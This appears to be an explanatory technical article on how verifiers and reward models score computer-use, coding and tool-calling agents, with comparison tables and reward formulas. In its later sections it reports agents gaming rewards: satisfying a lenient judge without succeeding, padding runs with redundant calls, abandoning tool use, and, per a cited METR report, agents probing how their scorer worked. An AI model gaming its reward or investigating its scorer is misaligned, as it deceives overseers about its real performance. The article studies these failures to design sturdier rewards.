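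In one task, the agent had to disable the Presenter Console feature. An untrained judge's instruction to the probe was to check whether the feature was off, and the probe searched for nine steps without finding the setting. The trained judge's instruction also included where to look, and the probe needed only two steps.

The table shows how often several verifiers agreed with the benchmarks' own checks. It includes VAGEN, an earlier interactive verifier that Cui, Huang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, and ZeroGUI, which reads only screenshots.

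| Verifier | Model | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | Qwen3-VL-4B | 71.5 | 73.0 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| VAGEN | Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.3 | 70.3 | 56.3 | 64.0 |
| Judge and probe, untrained judge | Qwen3-VL-4B | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 69.6 |
| Judge and probe, untrained judge | GPT-5.4 | 81.9 | 64.0 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Judge and probe, trained judge | Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |

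*Agreement in percent. The model named is the one that gives the verdict.*

VAGEN did slightly worse on average than ZeroGUI, so the ability to interact doesn't guarantee better verdicts. That comparison uses a small model, and VAGEN might do better with a stronger one. The researchers trained their judge on OSWorld, where it matched the much larger GPT-5.4. It leads on average because of the phone and web tasks, which have 100 runs each.

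Probing contributed a large part of the result on OSWorld. The trained judge agreed with the official check 74.1% of the time without the probe and 82.0% when it could use the probe twice. It used 48% to 60% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4 given a few worked examples.

### When inspection changes the evidence

A verifier that clicks through an application can change the state it is supposed to check. If the agent edited a document but didn't save it, a verifier that saves the file during its inspection would turn a failure into a success. The verifier might also close a dialog box that showed the agent's mistake.

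Wang, Lu and colleagues tell the probe to inspect the environment without completing or repairing the task, but no technical barrier enforces this. Each round of probing also starts from the state the previous round left. They therefore record the official result before the probe begins and allow only one verification attempt per finished run during training.

Because replaying a run may not recreate its final state, the researchers tested only on runs that ended the same way six times in a row. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out unstable runs, which may be the hardest to verify.

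Sun and colleagues use stronger safeguards. Their verifier can run only approved read-only commands, and the software compares the relevant stored data before and after the checks. On AndroidWorld, they also save a snapshot of the phone when the run ends and can restore it in about 15 seconds. Even read-only commands carry some risk. For example, reading the clipboard disturbs the phone's screen, so the verifier does that last.

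On a live airline system, a verifier could read the booking and the fare rules, but both might have changed since the assistant acted. If the customer had since cancelled the booking by phone, the verifier could wrongly attribute the cancellation to the assistant. It would need the time and source of each change as well as the final state.

Even a direct check of the final state can be wrong. In the OSWorld test, Sun and colleagues' verifier passed 28 runs that the official program had marked as failures, and they found that the program was wrong in about 18 of them. Their verifier also contradicted the benchmark's label in 81 of 814 recorded runs. A language model that saw neither verdict agreed with the verifier in 51 of these and with the benchmark in 20, and its judgment was inconclusive in the other 10. Training a verifier to match such labels would also train it to repeat their errors.

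## Using the scores to choose runs and train agents

A reward model that picks good runs can still work poorly for training. In best-of-N selection, it only has to give a successful run the highest score, and the agent stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the agent, which may then produce runs unlike any the reward model learned from.

### What each use requires

Selecting the best of N runs depends only on which run scores highest, so halving every score or reordering the runs below the top one doesn't change the choice. A larger N exposes more of the reward model's errors, because one failed run with a very high score is enough to spoil the choice. But selection doesn't train the agent, so it doesn't make the agent more likely to produce such runs in the future.

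Training makes high-scoring mistakes more common, so the scores have to stay reliable as the agent learns to raise them. The scores did not stay reliable in Choudhury's experiment, which used a fixed reward model.

### One update with four runs

Many of the agents in this field learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts a task several times, and each run's reward $R_i$ is compared with the group's average:

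$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training then makes actions more likely if their run has a positive $\hat A_i$ and less likely if it has a negative one. In GRPO, $\hat A_i$ is also called an advantage, but it compares whole runs, not actions at the same point. If all the runs get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

This example uses the airline assistant's Runs A, B and C, with the same step scores as before, plus Run D, the run in which the assistant gave up after looking up the booking (step scores 0.9 and 0.4). Only B and C succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, every step of B and C gets +0.87 and every step of A and D gets −0.87, so Run C's typing error gets the same credit as its correct refusal.

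Step scores can enter this update in two places. A developer can add their average to the run's reward, in which case all the steps of a run still share one advantage. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, instead add a separate term for each step:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\hat A_i+\lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the score of step $t$ in run $i$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step-$t$ scores across the group. The table uses their weight of $\lambda=0.5$.

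| | Run A (fails) | Run B | Run C | Run D (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, every step | −0.87 | +0.87 | +0.87 | −0.87 |
| Outcome plus average step score, every step | −0.84 | +0.86 | +0.87 | −0.89 |
| Separate step term: step 1 | −0.62 | +0.12 | +1.12 | −0.62 |
| Step 2 | −0.46 | +1.27 | +0.25 | −1.07 |
| Step 3 | −0.58 | +0.29 | +1.15 | – |
| Step 4 | −1.43 | +1.03 | +1.27 | – |
| Step 5 | −1.22 | – | +1.22 | – |

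With the average, Run A's forbidden cancellation (step 4) and its useful rules query (step 3) both get −0.84. The separate term gives the cancellation −1.43 and the query −0.58. It also gives Run C's typing error much less credit than the rest of that run.

The separate term magnifies small scoring errors, though. Runs A and B start with the same lookup, but it scored 0.9 in Run A and 0.8 in Run B. The scores at that position hardly vary, so dividing by their standard deviation turns this 0.1 difference into a large penalty, which leaves Run B's lookup with only +0.12. Matching steps by position also compares different decisions. At step 4, Run A cancels the booking while Run C is still reading the fare rules.

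A reward model that picks the right run can still train the agent badly. Suppose one replaces the outcome check for the same four runs and scores Run B 0.9, Run A 0.8, Run D 0.7 and Run C 0.3. Best-of-four correctly picks Run B. In training, however, the successful Run C gets an advantage of −1.43 and the failed Run A gets +0.48, so the assistant learns to cancel more often.

### SWE-RM: equal at selection, unequal in training

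*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports such a difference between reward models for coding agents. The models read a whole run and the final code change, then answer YES or NO to whether the agent solved the problem. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 runs, selected from more than 400,000 collected from three agent models. Each run was labelled by whether its code change passed tests that the original code had failed. Problems that no run had solved were also dropped, because their tests were often too strict or their descriptions too vague.

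They tested selection on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, with 32 runs per problem.

| Method of selection | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| SWE-Gym reward model | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE reward model | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| DeepSWE tests | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| SWE-RM | 62.0 | 74.6 |

*Percentage of problems solved.*

These measurements are from December 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability, after an audit found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that some tests rejected correct solutions. The comparison between methods is still informative because all of them were evaluated on the same tests, but the percentages are a poor measure of an agent's real ability.

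Part of SWE-RM's lead comes from its ability to score longer runs. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the runs, and its selections solved 67.4% of the problems. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all the runs, and its selections solved 74.4%. The SWE-Gym model has the shorter limit, so it could not choose many of the correct solutions.

Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes chose worse runs as the number of candidates grew. Training on more than 25,000 runs improved selection little, but the scores continued to become more reliable up to 100,000 runs.

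Shum and colleagues then compared two early versions, verifiers A and B. The two verifiers improved best-of-N selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, the agent trained with verifier A improved smoothly, while training with verifier B became unstable and collapsed.

Two other measures did separate the verifiers. The first is AUC (the same measure as AUROC), which was 0.095 higher for verifier A. The second is calibration, or how closely the scores match actual success rates. To measure it, they sorted the $n$ runs into ten groups $B_m$ by score and calculated the expected calibration error:

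$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{success rate in }B_m-\text{average score in }B_m\big|.$$

If runs that score 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the error for that group is 0.3. Verifier A's overall error was about a third of verifier B's.

A reward model can select runs well even when it is very badly calibrated. In another experiment, Shum and colleagues changed the ratio of successful to failed runs in the training mix from 2:1 to 1:8. The selection result for Qwen3-Coder-Max barely changed, from 71.0% to 70.6%, but the calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.54. A model trained mostly on failures learns to predict failure. For the same reason, a reward model may lose its calibration during reinforcement learning, as the agent succeeds more often.

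Their theoretical case for calibration is weaker than their experiments. They argue that calibrated scores produce the same average update as the true outcomes. But if 60% of runs succeed, a reward model that scores every run 0.6 is perfectly calibrated and gives the agent nothing to learn from. GRPO also cancels any error that raises all the scores in a group by the same amount. Calibration therefore helps only if the scores also separate good runs from bad ones.

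AUC also has a weakness here. Shum and colleagues calculated it over runs of all 500 problems together, so a model could score well by recognizing easy problems, which doesn't help it compare runs of the same problem.

The experiment with verifiers A and B can't show which property matters more, because verifier A was better on both and also learned from a wider mix of agents and problems. The experiment does show that a good best-of-N result isn't enough to approve a reward model for training agents.

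For their main training experiment, Shum and colleagues added the SWE-RM score $s$ to the test result:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+s & \text{if the tests pass}\\ s & \text{if the agent finishes but the tests fail}\\ -0.5+s & \text{if the agent doesn't finish.}\end{cases}$$

A run that passes can never score below one that fails. An unfinished run can score higher than a finished run that failed, for example when $s=0.9$ for the unfinished run and $s=0.2$ for the failed one, so an agent gets some credit for promising work it ran out of time to complete.

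This combination solved 54.8% of the SWE-bench Verified problems with one run per problem, compared with 51.8% for training on tests alone. Training on SWE-RM alone improved the agent faster at first but less in the end. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the combination reached 32.5%, SWE-RM alone 31.3% and tests alone 30.0%. An agent trained with a poorly calibrated reward model reached only 15.0%. That reward model was trained on only 5,000 runs, so poor calibration was probably not its only flaw.

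### SeekJudge: replacing the checking program

Shum and colleagues kept the tests as part of the reward. *SeekJudge* trains computer-use agents on a judge's scores alone, instead of using the checking programs that come with OSWorld.

The judge rates the run on qualities such as progress, redundancy and the strength of the evidence for success or failure. A small statistical model turns these ratings into a run score $S_i^{\text{run}}$. The judge also puts each step into one of nine classes. Completing a sub-goal is worth +0.15, an ordinary correct step 0, and a harmful action or a false claim of completion −0.15. For a run with $N_i$ steps, the reward is

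$$R_i=S_i^{\text{run}}+\frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i}S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}.$$

The formula averages the step scores so that a run doesn't get a higher reward just for being longer, but averaging also dilutes the effect of a serious mistake. If Run A's cancellation scores −0.15 and its other four steps score 0, the mistake lowers the reward by 0.06. In a run of 15 steps, the limit during training, the same mistake would lower it by only 0.02.

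The researchers trained two agents separately on browser, presentation and operating-system tasks, using four different rewards. CUAJudge and OS-Themis are earlier judges that return only yes or no.

| Training reward | Test success, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Test success, Qwen3-VL-8B | Rise in pass rate under the training reward | Rise confirmed by checking programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking programs | 22.9 | 30.2 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
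| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 | 30.1 | 5.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 9.5 |

*Test success in percent, measured by the checking programs. The last two columns give percentage points on the training tasks, for Qwen3-VL-8B.*

Agents that learned from SeekJudge scored an average of 3.3 points higher on new tasks than agents that learned from the checking programs, with a standard error of 1.15. On the training tasks, the agents that learned from the checking programs did better. Each area had only 12 to 24 training tasks, so these agents may have learned to pass particular checks more than to do the work.

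The researchers fitted SeekJudge's statistical model to about 1,000 runs of the training tasks that the checking programs had labelled, which gave it help the other judges did not have. Without that fit, SeekJudge still reached 36.5% on the presentation tasks with UI-TARS, compared with 38.8% with the fit and 30.4% for the checking programs.

In the same setting, adding the step average to the run score raised test success from 33.6% to 38.8%. The more detailed run score alone did worse than a simple yes or no from SeekJudge, which reached 35.9%.

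Giving each step its own score in the update brought no consistent benefit. Across the six combinations of agent and task area, it changed test success by between −10.0 and +10.3 points. It lowered UI-TARS's average by 3.4 points and left Qwen's almost unchanged. Separate step scores have helped in other systems, such as iStar, so this result may be due to SeekJudge's scores and the small number of tasks.

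The last two columns of the table measure how much the agent exploited the scorer. With CUAJudge, the share of runs that the judge passed rose by 30.1 points, but the checking programs confirmed only 5.1 of those points. The agent had mostly learned to satisfy the judge. Faults in the checking programs could explain some of the gap, but the same programs confirmed most of the rise under SeekJudge. OS-Themis had the smallest gap, but its agent also improved little.

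### Rewards computed from the tools

A developer can avoid a learned scorer by computing the reward from the tool calls. A common method compares the calls with a reference run, but this penalizes valid alternatives. For example, the airline assistant can look up the booking before or after it reads the fare rules. If the reference starts with the booking, a run that starts with the rules loses reward even though it is just as good. When another run in the group matches the reference, GRPO makes the valid alternative less likely. The problem gets worse in larger tasks, since even three independent lookups can be done in six different orders.

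Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, designed a reward that needs no reference run. It checks whether the output has the right format, whether the calls fit the tools' specifications, whether they all run without error, and whether the final answer is correct:

$$R=\frac{1}{10}\Big(\underbrace{R_{\text{format}}}_{0\text{ or }1}+\underbrace{R_{\text{specification}}}_{0\text{ to }3}+\underbrace{R_{\text{execution}}}_{0\text{ or }1}+\underbrace{R_{\text{answer}}}_{0\text{ or }5}\Big).$$

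The specification part gives one point each for tool names, parameters and data types, and deducts 0.25 for every wrong parameter or type. An agent that gets one parameter wrong, makes a call that fails and gives a wrong answer receives a reward of (1 + 2.75 + 0 + 0)/10 = 0.375. A run with no errors in its calls but a wrong answer gets 0.5.

They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with this reward and two alternatives. One alternative, ToolRL, compares the agent's calls with a reference run. The other, an outcome reward, checks only the format and the answer. The test tasks need up to six tool calls and use tools that did not appear in training.

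| Reward or method | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 6 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 94.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ToolRL | 90.0 | 14.7 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| TIER | 99.4 | 97.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| No training, three examples in the prompt | 85.3 | 72.1 | 69.6 | 50.3 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

The outcome reward probably failed because there was almost nothing to reward. Without examples, the untrained model solved none of the tasks with two or more calls. TIER gives different rewards to different failures, so the agent can still learn from them.

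Kulkarni and colleagues attribute ToolRL's failure to the penalty on valid alternatives. That explanation fits the longest tasks, but something else must also have gone wrong, because ToolRL reached only 14.7% on tasks with two calls. The second call often needs the result of the first, and in those cases only one order works. On BFCL, the agent trained with ToolRL correctly declined to use a tool in only 0.8% of the cases where none was suitable, compared with 79.1% before training and 87.7% with TIER.

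TIER's design suits tools that always work. In Run B, the first rules query times out, so the run loses the credit for execution and gets 0.9, while a run that refused correctly by luck, without querying the rules, would get 1.0. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the reward with predictable tools and that it assumes agents can try out calls freely and safely.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, keep the reference run but reduce its influence:

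$$R=\alpha R_{\text{reference}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{database}}-\gamma P_{\text{length}}.$$

The first part measures how well the calls match the reference, the second checks whether the database ends in the right state, and the third penalizes unnecessarily long runs. Xu and colleagues also ignore arguments that don't affect correctness, such as the maximum number of search results.

The database check accepts any order of calls, but it misses a refusal made without reading the rules, which the reference match can catch. In tests on BFCL, weighting the two equally worked best, with a peak accuracy of 41.4%, and either one alone did worse. A reference run can therefore be useful as part of a reward, though it is a bad standard on its own.

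### Extra steps

An agent can exploit a reward without intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, warns that an agent rewarded for each form field it fills in may learn to fill in fields over and over and never submit the form.

Rewarding an agent for covering a list of required calls has the same weakness, because each extra call is another chance to match one on the list. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes excess calls but allows for some extra ones. Its coverage reward still compares only argument names, so a call with the wrong booking number can earn full credit. *PEARL* (2026) gives no reward for steps beyond the length of a reference plan, which removes the gain from padding but again ties the agent to one solution.

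Zhao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter agent for 50 updates on four kinds of film-trailer editing, using a judge to reward each step. One language model scored the steps. Another judged the finished edits, except on the simpler tasks, where a program scored them. At first, the step scores improved the agent's use of tools and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, the agent reasoned at excessive length and made redundant calls, and its step scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks.

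The step scores in that experiment were not summed, so avoiding sums doesn't solve the problem. The formula compares each step only with steps at the same position in other runs. Once the shorter runs have ended, a long run's extra steps are compared only with the extra steps of other long runs, and the step term doesn't penalize a run for having more of them.

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues tested phasing out the step scores, reducing their weight from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30. The overall score reached 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on outcomes alone and 0.284 before training. The largest gain was on the longest tasks, which involve sound and transitions. On those tasks, the score was 0.201 with outcomes alone, 0.239 with constant step scores and 0.293 with phased-out step scores. On the other three kinds of task, constant step scores did worse than outcomes alone.

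Some of the gain on the longest tasks could come from learning what the judging model scores highly, because the same model judged those edits in the final test and provided the outcome reward in training.

Another remedy is to reward steps only when the run succeeds. *OpenReward* (2025) does this for a reward model that uses tools to check long answers. The model searched too much when it was also rewarded for steps in failed runs, and too little when it received only the final reward.

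*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) addresses the problem that a coding agent can rerun the same test to look as if it is repeatedly fixing and checking its work. Simple programs give repeated and empty commands −1 and all other steps 0, so an agent can't earn anything from these scores by adding steps. But it can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, so the method depends on a separate reward for solving the task.

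### Doing too little

Penalties for bad tool calls can teach an agent to make none. During the development of *S1-VL* (2026), a model that can crop and examine scientific images, a run with no tool calls received the full reward for tool use, and using a tool added a check that the model could fail. The model soon stopped using tools.

The developers fixed this by giving a bonus to any run with at least one tool call and removing the reward for having none. The model then kept using its tools. But the bonus doesn't depend on whether the call was useful, so a single pointless crop would also earn it.

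An average step score can also favour a run that quits early, before it makes many mistakes. An outcome reward or a penalty for unfinished runs, such as the −0.5 that Shum and colleagues use, has to outweigh that advantage.

Kulkarni and colleagues found a less obvious form of avoidance. When they rewarded successful execution without checking the calls against the specifications, the agent sent most requests to a few tools that rarely failed, and answered incorrectly. Overall accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 66.2% under the outcome reward. Adding the specification check raised it to 98.6%. It isn't clear why the check stopped this behaviour, since a correctly written call to an irrelevant tool would pass. The large weight on the final answer must also have helped, because with lower weights the agent learned to make valid calls without solving the task.

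### Convincing the judge

A judge that reads an agent's account of its work can reward the account rather than the work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewarding plausible steps can make a model sound more correct as it becomes less reliable. Tool use creates another way to game the reward, because the agent's calls help determine the evidence used to compute it. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls exploiting this "tool-call hacking".

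More evidence can even make a judge easier to satisfy. SeekJudge tested CUAJudge on 123 runs that could each be decided from a single screenshot. The input always included that screenshot, along with others from the same run. As more screenshots were added, the share of accepted runs that had really succeeded fell from 56% to 45%. Blank or meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect, so the content of the extra screenshots misled the judge, not the length of the input. An agent trained against such a judge could raise its score by producing more screens that look relevant, although the experiment didn't test whether CUAJudge's agents did so.

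The remedies make the reward depend on evidence beyond the agent's own claims. The Universal Verifier lets screenshots override the agent's text, and *What Broke & Why* recommends rewarding an answer only if the agent retrieved support for it. The check has to compare the answer with what the agent found, or the agent could earn the reward after one irrelevant search.

An agent may also investigate the scorer. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents in a July 2026 security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked. Developers therefore need to prevent the agent from accessing the scorer's code and records, and to score some training runs with a second check that doesn't affect the reward. If the gap between the two scores widens, as it did for CUAJudge, that is a reason to stop training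 before the agent gets better at exploiting the judge.
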